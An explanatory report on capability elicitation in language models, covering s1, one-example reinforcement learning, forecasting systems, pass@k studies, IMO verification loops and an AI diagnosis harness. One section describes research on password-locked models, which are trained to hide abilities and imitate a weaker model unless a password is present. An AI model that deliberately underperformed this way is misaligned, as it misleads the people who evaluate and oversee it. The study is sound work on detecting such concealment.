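At the 2026 IOI, an AI system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points live, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes this as the first time, to its authors' knowledge, that an AI system beat the top human on any IOI problem set. The live run used adaptations made for the contest. When the team later ran its general five-round procedure on the same problems, the average score was 13.68 points lower, still above the best human. The live score was within the range of the later runs, so the contest-specific adaptations may have added little or nothing.

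## Fine-tuning on small datasets: elicitation or new capability?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it can be very brief. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 1,000 solved questions and added a rule that controls how long it thinks. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had scored 44.6%.

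If this training drew out an ability that the model had acquired in pre-training, s1 is comparable to a better prompt, but if the examples supplied the ability, s1 is a new and better model that was cheap to train.

### One thousand examples and the word "Wait"

The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer for each. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The team then cut the set to 1,000 questions. It took 384 from sources it trusted. For the rest, it dropped every question that Qwen2.5-32B or the 7-billion-parameter version could already solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favoring long reasoning. A grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 answers correct, but the team kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning.

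Software applies the rule for thinking time while the model answers. The model produces a marker when it has finished thinking. Software can insert the marker early to shorten the reasoning, or replace it with the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and produces the marker. Software replaces it with "Wait", and the model rereads the word and finds three.

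| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (contest problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With the thinking rule as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Training used 16 Nvidia H100 chips, for a total of about 7 chip-hours. Of the 30 AIME problems, the model solved 8 before fine-tuning, 15 after it, and 17 with the rule added. A gain of two problems is weak evidence that the rule helps, and the rule's effect leveled off after about six forced continuations.

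Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with other models but not with contestants, so its rank among contestants is only approximate. The 30 problems come from two exams of 15, and the median contestant usually solves about five per exam. By this rough comparison, Qwen was slightly below the median before training, solving the equivalent of four per exam, and s1 was well above it, solving eight or nine. The best contestants solve nearly all 15. Students must qualify for the AIME through an earlier contest, so the median contestant is already far above an ordinary student. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored below the 69.7% that the paper reports for experts with PhDs in the relevant fields.

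Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of pieces of text in Qwen's pre-training data included large amounts of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same model, also describes this ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

The paper's own tests support this only in part. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3% on the AIME, one problem more than training on the 1,000 chosen examples. If training mainly taught the model mathematics, 59 times as many examples should have raised the score much more. However, the choice of examples made a large difference. A random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7%, and 1,000 spread evenly over subjects gave 26.7%, the same as no training. If any decent example could switch the ability on, the choice should have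 mattered less, though with only 30 problems the uncertainty is wide.

Qwen without the fine-tuning still scored below s1 when it was sampled 64 times per question and its most common answer was submitted, so voting could not replace the training here.

### Training on one example

Reinforcement learning gives a model far less outside information than distillation does, because the model is told only whether its own answers were right, rather than shown how to answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the training set to a single question. The model attempts it repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed.

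*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on one well-chosen math question also improved its results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic question that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and the method also outperformed training on larger datasets. The answer to a math question contains no biology, so the model must already have known the biology. Presumably the training changed how it used what it knew, for instance how carefully it worked before answering. Training on one question still takes substantial compute, because the model has to generate many attempts.

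### A forecasting system against the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined light fine-tuning with other methods to answer yes-or-no questions from five forecasting websites, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. The 914 test questions all opened after the models' training data ended. They compared the results with the websites' crowd predictions, which pool everyone's forecasts and generally beat individual forecasters.

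The system first has a model write search queries and summarize the most relevant news. It then prompts GPT-4 to restate the question, give arguments for both outcomes, weigh them and check for overconfidence. It collects three forecasts from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a fine-tuned GPT-4, and averages them after trimming extreme values.

To create the fine-tuning data, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 wrote 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on questions whose outcomes were known. The team kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd's forecast and within 15 percentage points of it, and trained on the most recent 6,000. It also averaged each target forecast with the crowd's, so some human judgment entered the training data.

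Halawi and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best model with a simple prompt | 0.208 |
| The system without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| The system with news but no fine-tuning | 0.186 |
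| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News helped about three times as much as fine-tuning. On the full test set, the complete system closed roughly half of the gap between the best plain model and the crowd. On the 51% of forecasts where the crowd was unsure (predicting between 30% and 70%), the system scored slightly better than the crowd, at 0.238 against 0.240. Its lead was larger, 0.240 against 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts that were also early and for which it had found at least five relevant articles. On both subsets, neither the system nor the crowd did much better than always predicting 50%. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, slightly improved the crowd's overall score, to 0.146.

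*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) claims human-level results from a small group of model-driven agents with tools and no fine-tuning. The crowd scored 0.172 on its questions, so the two systems were given different tests. Both used models that are more than two years old, and their scores are a poor guide to how AI forecasters compare with people in 2026.

### Many attempts by an untrained model

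Reinforcement learning raises scores, but sometimes the base model may already be able to solve the same problems at a low success rate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

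| | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt scores but barely raised the scores at 256 attempts, and longer training lowered the 256-attempt score. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but gives it no new ones. They write that base models consistently overtake the trained ones as attempts increase, but in these results the two are about even after 150 training steps. Three of the six algorithms they compared left the model very slightly ahead of the base on Omni-MATH.

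Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had at least one sound solution. But one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. It gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. The base model's ability is probably real but somewhat smaller than the counts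 of correct answers suggest.

By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base at every number of attempts. s1 also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so this result counts against the claim that its training only activated abilities the base model already had. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's distilled models learned from hundreds of times as many examples as s1, and nobody in these studies ran the many-attempts test on s1. The vote over 64 samples was a harder test because the right answer had to be the most common one.

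### Better sampling in place of training

In practice, a user cannot submit 256 answers to a question. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a base model could, with only one answer per question, match a model trained with reinforcement learning, without extra training or an answer key.

They raised the model's own estimate of each text's probability to a power, in their case 4, which makes likely texts much more likely. The common shortcut, a low temperature, sharpens the probabilities one piece of text at a time, which can favor a less likely text. Suppose a model can write only three texts. One begins with A and has probability 0.4, and two begin with B and have probability 0.3 each. Sharpening piece by piece favors B, because the two B texts have a combined probability of 0.6, and so ends in a text of probability 0.3. Sharpening whole texts favors the A text.

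No one can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a passage, software picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. The software tends to keep the version that the model rates as more likely. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next passage, so the model generates about nine times as much text. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

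| | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning and did better than reinforcement learning on programming, which the training had not covered. A low temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that sampling added on MATH500. Sampling's largest wins over reinforcement learning in the paper came with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, but reinforcement learning had barely worked on that model. Training raised its MATH500 score from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

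How much training appears to add also depends on how well testers use the base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 49.8% in Karan and Du's. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of the solved examples in a prompt can substantially change a base model's score. It also found that newer and larger base models can solve difficult problems without any examples, but rarely do.

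*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two, attributing the benefit to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training would overtake its base model. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to systems such as o3.

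### Hiding an ability on purpose

Nobody knows what Qwen could already do before the s1 fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in a model. They fine-tuned it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers by further fine-tuning without the password.

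For tasks with long answers, such as code or math solutions, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one recognizable group of problems also restored performance on other groups, and even restored abilities locked with a different password. Poor demonstrations restored only part of the performance, however many were used. Reinforcement learning could often restore performance without good demonstrations if the model's initial attempts were good enough.

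This confirms that a handful of examples can restore an ability a model certainly has, but not that any ability appearing after a handful of examples was already there. Testing that would require giving the same examples to models known to lack the ability. The locked models also recovered with almost any few good demonstrations, whereas s1's performance depended heavily on which thousand questions the team chose.

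Greenblatt and colleagues also propose that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, it is reasonable to ask for a professional translator's work but not to paste in a French-English dictionary. Under this definition, a model does not have abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, so s1 would count as elicitation only if someone found a prompt that matched its results.

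### Four places to draw the line

The table applies four possible tests to the cases where people trained a model.

| | Extra compute | Information in the new data | Did the original model produce the answers? | Transfer to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | About 7 chip-hours | 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model | Untested beyond a vote | Science scores rose too |
| Reinforcement learning on one example | Many attempts at one question | One question and its answer | Sometimes, or there would be nothing to reward | Physics, chemistry and biology |
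| Forecasting system | 6,000 forecasts, two passes | Models' forecasts, chosen with hindsight and adjusted toward the crowd | Yes, before selection and adjustment | Untested |
| Password-locked models | One to a few hundred examples | Good answers, often from GPT-4 | Yes, with the password | Other problems and passwords |

**Share of training compute.** European Union law uses a boundary of this kind, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to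 the law firm Freshfields. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, so s1's training used less than a thousandth of the lower limit.

All four cases are probably far below a third, so the rule does not distinguish between them. A small share of compute can also produce a large change. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Google's fine-tuning of PaLM on scientific text, which used about 10% of the original compute, improved its mathematics as much as a more than 67-fold increase in training compute would have. The rule is meant to determine who has legal duties, and it does not apply to everyone. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that a developer's further training of its own model never creates a new one.

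**Information in the new data.** Asking how much the new data could teach separates the cases better. One answer to one question cannot teach a model much, so a large gain from it is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. The 1,000 solutions in s1 could teach more, but nearly half had wrong answers, so they may mainly have shown the model a way of working, much as the nonsensical examples did for Codex on BIG-Bench Hard. The source of the solutions still mattered. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up, s1.1, that replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, and Muennighoff and colleagues report that it performed better than s1.

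One test of whether fine-tuning added a new capability is whether the original model ever produces the answer. Anyone with the weights can run this test, but it needs a limit on attempts, because random typing would eventually produce any answer. Yue and colleagues stop at about a thousand. A correct answer among a thousand is still of little use to someone who cannot recognize it, as OpenAI found when o1-ioi wrote enough good programs for a gold medal but the selection procedure missed them. Training a model to give that answer first is therefore useful, even if the answer is not new.

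**Transfer to unrelated tasks.** Fine-tuning that restores one ability should restore others, as it did in the locked models. But a newly learned habit, such as checking one's work, would transfer too, so transfer is better evidence against memorized answers than against new skills. It is also an unreliable test, since the same training on math problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programming score by 21 points and lowered Phi-3.5-mini's by 8.

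The information test and the many-attempts test together come closest to answering whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or adds a new one, and by those tests reinforcement learning on one example counts as elicitation. The s1 model probably got most of its mathematical ability from Qwen and its habit of working at length from Gemini. Google released that Gemini model in December 2024, three months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so nobody could have made s1 in this form when Qwen2.5 came out.

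## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The s1 team had to train Qwen briefly before it did well in a contest for strong American students. In July 2025, Huang and Yang tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a much harder contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), without training it further. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), they reported that the model solved five of the six problems when run in a loop in which it criticized and corrected its own proofs. That is worth 35 of the 42 points and a gold medal. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, gave the same public model the same problems without the loop. It scored 13.3 points (about 32%), too few for a bronze.

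### The human baseline

Each country sends up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. They have four and a half hours on each of two days to work on three problems. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a written proof, so a correct answer with a faulty argument earns little.

The medal counts and cut-offs for 2025 come from IMO's *Results*, which lists 630 contestants from 110 countries.

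| Medal | Points needed | Contestants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 35 | 72 | 11.4% |
| Silver | 28 | 104 | 16.5% |
| Bronze | 19 | 145 | 23.0% |
| None | | 309 | 49.0% |

The median contestant therefore scored about 19. Each country selects its contestants, so even that score is far above what an ordinary student could get.

The 2025 gold cut-off was 35 points, the highest since 2005 and equal to full marks on every problem except the sixth. Willison notes that 6 contestants solved Problem 6 completely and only 55 others got any points on it. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists three British gold medalists, each with sevens on the first five problems and zero on the last.

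### Gemini without the loop

In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six models soon after the contest. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Two human experts graded the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. They used their own marking scheme because the IMO does not publish its scheme. The team ran this process four times per problem and averaged the scores.

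Gemini scored 13.3 points, the best result among the models available at the time of the contest. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, scored 16.0. Both scores were short of a bronze medal. One attempt at all six problems with Gemini cost about $108.

This baseline already used a lot of test-time compute, since each attempt involved 192 drafts. One of the experts looked at some of the drafts that had lost the tournament and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection. The comparison with the loop is therefore mainly between using extra compute to choose among finished drafts and using it to repair one.

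### How the loop works

The vote that raised scores on medical questions does not suit proofs, because two correct proofs can look completely different. There are no sample inputs to run either, as there are in a programming contest. Huang and Yang had the model act as the examiner as well as the contestant:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The model reviews its draft and improves it. A single answer has a limited budget for reasoning, and this step provides a second one.
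3. The same model receives the problem and the draft with a different prompt, which tells it to act as an IMO grader. It produces a bug report.
4. The model corrects the draft in response to the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
5. The loop accepts a proof once it has passed the verifier five times.

The verifier prompt requires a report that begins with a one-sentence verdict, then lists every problem found, and ends with a line-by-line check of the whole proof. Each entry in the list quotes the faulty passage and labels it either a "Critical Error", which is a false step, or a "Justification Gap", which is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. One of the prompt's examples of a critical error is the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 4 − 1 is 3.

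Requiring five passes makes a flawed proof less likely to be accepted. If the verifier missed a certain flaw 30% of the time and its checks were independent, the flaw would survive all five only about 0.2% of the time. In practice the checks are not independent, since one model does them all and may miss the same flaw each time.

### Problem 1

In Problem 1, a line is "sunny" if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0. For a whole number n of at least 3, the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates whose sum is at most n + 1 form a triangle. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines among n different lines that together cover all these points.

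The Gemini proof that Huang and Yang published begins with n = 3, which gives six points and three lines. It shows by example that three counts are possible:

| Sunny lines | Lines that cover all six points |
|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, x = 2, x = 3 |
| 1 | x = 1, y = 1, y = x |
| 3 | y = x, x + 2y = 5, 2x + y = 5 |

Ruling out exactly two sunny lines takes more work. A sunny line contains at most two of the six points, so two sunny lines cover at most four, and the third line must cover at least two. If the third line covers three points, it runs along a side of the triangle. Any two of the three remaining points then lie on a line that is not sunny, so two sunny lines cannot cover all three. If the third line covers exactly two points, as x = 2 does, each sunny line must cover two of the other four. Three of those four always lie on a line that is not sunny (x = 1 in this example), and one of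 the sunny lines would have to pass through two of these three, which is impossible.

Suppose a draft contained the three examples and the claim, without proof, that two sunny lines do not work. Its answer would be right, but a good verifier should report a justification gap, and the next draft would have to supply the missing cases.

Induction can extend the result to larger n. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its boundary. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n of those points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. At least one line must therefore run along a side, and such a line is never sunny. Removing it leaves the next smaller triangle with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads back to n = 3, so the number of sunny lines is always 0, 1 or 3.

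### Hints, graders and repeated runs

In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang helped the model by telling it to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) on Problem 2. Of the five problems Gemini solved, it had done worst on these two without the loop.

| Problem | Average without the loop, out of 7 | With the loop | Hint in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
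| 1 | 1.0 | Solved | Induction |
| 2 | 0.0 | Solved | Analytic geometry |
| 3 | 5.0 | Solved | None |
| 4 | 3.3 | Solved | None |
| 5 | 4.0 | Solved | None |
| 6 | 0.0 | Not solved | |

The three problems solved without hints are worth 21 points, enough for a bronze medal. Huang and Yang argued that the hints were general and only narrowed the search. They later deleted the hints from the prompt, changing nothing else, and Gemini solved both problems again, though it needed more computation (they do not say how much). The hints therefore seem to have saved computation rather than supplied a missing ability, but the claim of an unaided gold dates from the later version of their paper, not July.

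The fourth version, from October 2025, reports that two more models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, solved the same five problems without hints. The risk that a model had seen the solutions is higher for GPT-5, which came out three weeks after contestants sat the papers on July 15 and 16, than for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which came out before. Huang and Yang avoided stronger versions of these models, partly because users could not switch off their web search.

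The grading is a weaker point, because Huang and Yang name no outside grader for the Olympiad proofs, though they published every proof in full so that others could check it. Five perfect solutions earn 35 points, which was exactly the gold cut-off, so losing a single point on any of them would have meant a silver medal. Huang and Yang also report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which is slightly inconsistent with that score because it corresponds to 36 points.

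A proof can be wrong even if a model accepts it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 Olympiad and got 30 points from the IMO's graders. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both accepted its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the graders gave each proof one point.

Huang and Yang do not report how many times they ran the loop on each problem. Contestants get one attempt, so a gold-level score that took dozens of runs would be weaker evidence of how the model compares with them. It would still count as elicitation if the verifier selected the proof to keep, rather than a person who knew the solution.

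The loop did not help with Problem 6, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. Gemini found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that this was the minimum. The true minimum is 2,112. Gemini wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the bare squares, when a tile can be to the left of the bare square in one row and to the right of it in another.

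### The loop in other people's tests

MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's public code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. Among the 434 human participants, these scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd. Outsiders ran and graded this test, so it is better evidence for the loop than the Olympiad result is.

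A test by Google DeepMind was less favorable. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) allowed the loop up to 100 parallel runs and had human experts grade proofs of 60 problems. Their table also includes Gemini Deep Think, the system Google entered in the 2025 Olympiad.

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same model in the loop | Deep Think, Olympiad version |
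|---|---|---|---|
| 30 basic | 55.2% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 advanced | 17.6% | 24.8% | 65.7% |
| Of these: 18 newly written | 15.9% | 17.5% | 61.1% |
| Of these: 6 from IMO 2024, reworded | 7.1% | 19.1% | 76.2% |
| Of these: 6 from the 2025 US Olympiad | 33.3% | 52.4% | 69.0% |

On the 2024 Olympiad problems, the loop earned 8 of 42 points, half the score needed for a bronze medal that year. On the 18 new problems, it added about 2 points out of 126. Google used these problems while developing Deep Think, so the last column may overstate Deep Think's performance, but this does not affect the comparison between the first two columns.

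Gemini's score without the loop does not predict how much the loop helped. Among the advanced problems, the loop added 19 percentage points on the US Olympiad set, where Gemini alone had scored highest, and 12 on the 2024 set, where it had scored lowest. The gain was close to zero only on the newly written problems, the only advanced ones not taken from an earlier contest. Their newness may be part of the reason, but the other two sets have six problems each, too few to tell.

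### The gold-level results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other systems reached a gold-medal score before the loop did. OpenAI announced 35 points on July 19 and Google DeepMind announced the same score on July 21, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both solved Problems 1 to 5 with systems that were not yet available to the public. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's specialist systems had reached silver with 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025).

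The IMO certified Google's result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not entered and that former medalists graded its proofs. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guideline, and that one lost point would mean silver. The objection applies more strongly to Huang and Yang, who report no independent grading.

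Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the contest could reveal little about AI progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Systems of very different strength could therefore all score 35. The loop and Deep Think both did, although they were 41 points apart on Google's advanced problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was public before the contest, which matters if one dates human-level performance by the model's release.

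### Public models at the 2026 Olympiad

In 2026 the gold cut-off fell to 29. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, and so did AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, in a separate process graded by the organizers, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But *Premieră mondială* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, notes that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded that test.

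In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared the same public models in two harnesses, the coding agent supplied by each model's developer and AutoFyn, which the team built. AutoFyn starts every round with a fresh session and saved notes, and uses separate agents to plan, write and review proofs. It also searches small cases for counterexamples and checks algebra with software, so some of the criticism does not depend on a model's assessment of the proof.

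| Model | Developer's coding agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The three weaker models averaged below the gold cut-off in the developer's agent and above it in AutoFyn, with the same weights. None of them solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. Other AI models checked the proofs, and three former medalists reviewed the checks. Hasan and colleagues, who built AutoFyn, caution that the harnesses also differ in running time, tools and access to outside information, so they cannot credit the gain to the loop alone.

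*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) avoided the grading problem by having its system write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Its harness solved all six 2026 problems in Lean, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

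## AI diagnosis systems against doctors without their usual tools

In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a harness that has one language model play a panel of doctors, had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases. Twenty-one practicing doctors averaged about 20%, but the researchers had them work alone, without search engines or reference works.

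The harness explains little of this gap, because OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without it. The harness mainly reduced the cost of the medical tests the model ordered.

### The cases and the gatekeeper

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the test from 304 consecutive case puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each puzzle describes a real patient and ends with a confirmed diagnosis. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, so they are much harder than the cases doctors typically see.

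In this test, the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a case, whereas earlier tests showed the whole case at once. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on his lung images and a high proportion of red blood cells. The participant can then ask questions, order medical tests or give a single final diagnosis.

Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the full case file, including the answer, but releases a finding only in response to a specific request and doesn't interpret results. In pilot runs, it answered "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, which hinted that the person was on the wrong track. The team therefore had it invent plausible results that fit the case, without marking them as invented. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's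 responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

The model o3 grades each final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would hardly change. Since o3 also produced many of the answers, it might have favored its own. Doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the orchestrator and half from people. They disagreed with o3 on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

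Each case also has a bill. A round of questions counts as one visit and costs $300, and software prices each test by matching it to a 2023 price list from a large US health system. The bill leaves out the cost of running the model, about 15 cents per case.

### How the panel works

The orchestrator prompts a single model to play five roles.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding |
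| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After the roles have debated, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. Microsoft ran the system on one case on the day the journal published it, so the model could not have seen it in training. The patient, a 63-year-old woman, was short of breath and swollen, with thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asked 15 questions and put IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, at the top of its list. It ordered a cheap blood test for that disease, and the result was normal. The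 panel then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues, to the top. It ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and both results fit that diagnosis.

### What o3 had already done alone

The table gives the main results. The plain models received a short prompt that explained only how to ask questions, order tests and submit a diagnosis.

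| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors worked only on the 56 most recent, which the team had kept hidden until it finished the system. The difference in cases did not favor the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56. The orchestrator without a budget got 83.9% of them right.

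Plain o3 was almost 59 percentage points more accurate than the average doctor. Even the most accurate doctor, at 41%, scored below GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The orchestrator was therefore not necessary to exceed the doctors' accuracy. Without a budget, it solved about 10 more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels solved about 21 more than o3 alone, which was a statistically significant difference.

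The orchestrator had a much larger effect on cost. Its lower-cost setting cut o3's spending by 69%, to 19% less than the doctors'. On a stricter baseline, which requires a system to be more accurate than the doctors without spending more, o3 passed only with the orchestrator, but GPT-4o passed with a plain prompt. King and Nori's announcement credits MAI-DxO with both higher accuracy and lower testing costs than the doctors. That is true of the setting that reached 79.9% accuracy, but the setting that reached 85.5% spent 2.4 times as much as the doctors.

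One patient, in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, so it asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel confirmed this with a targeted test, for a total cost of $795.

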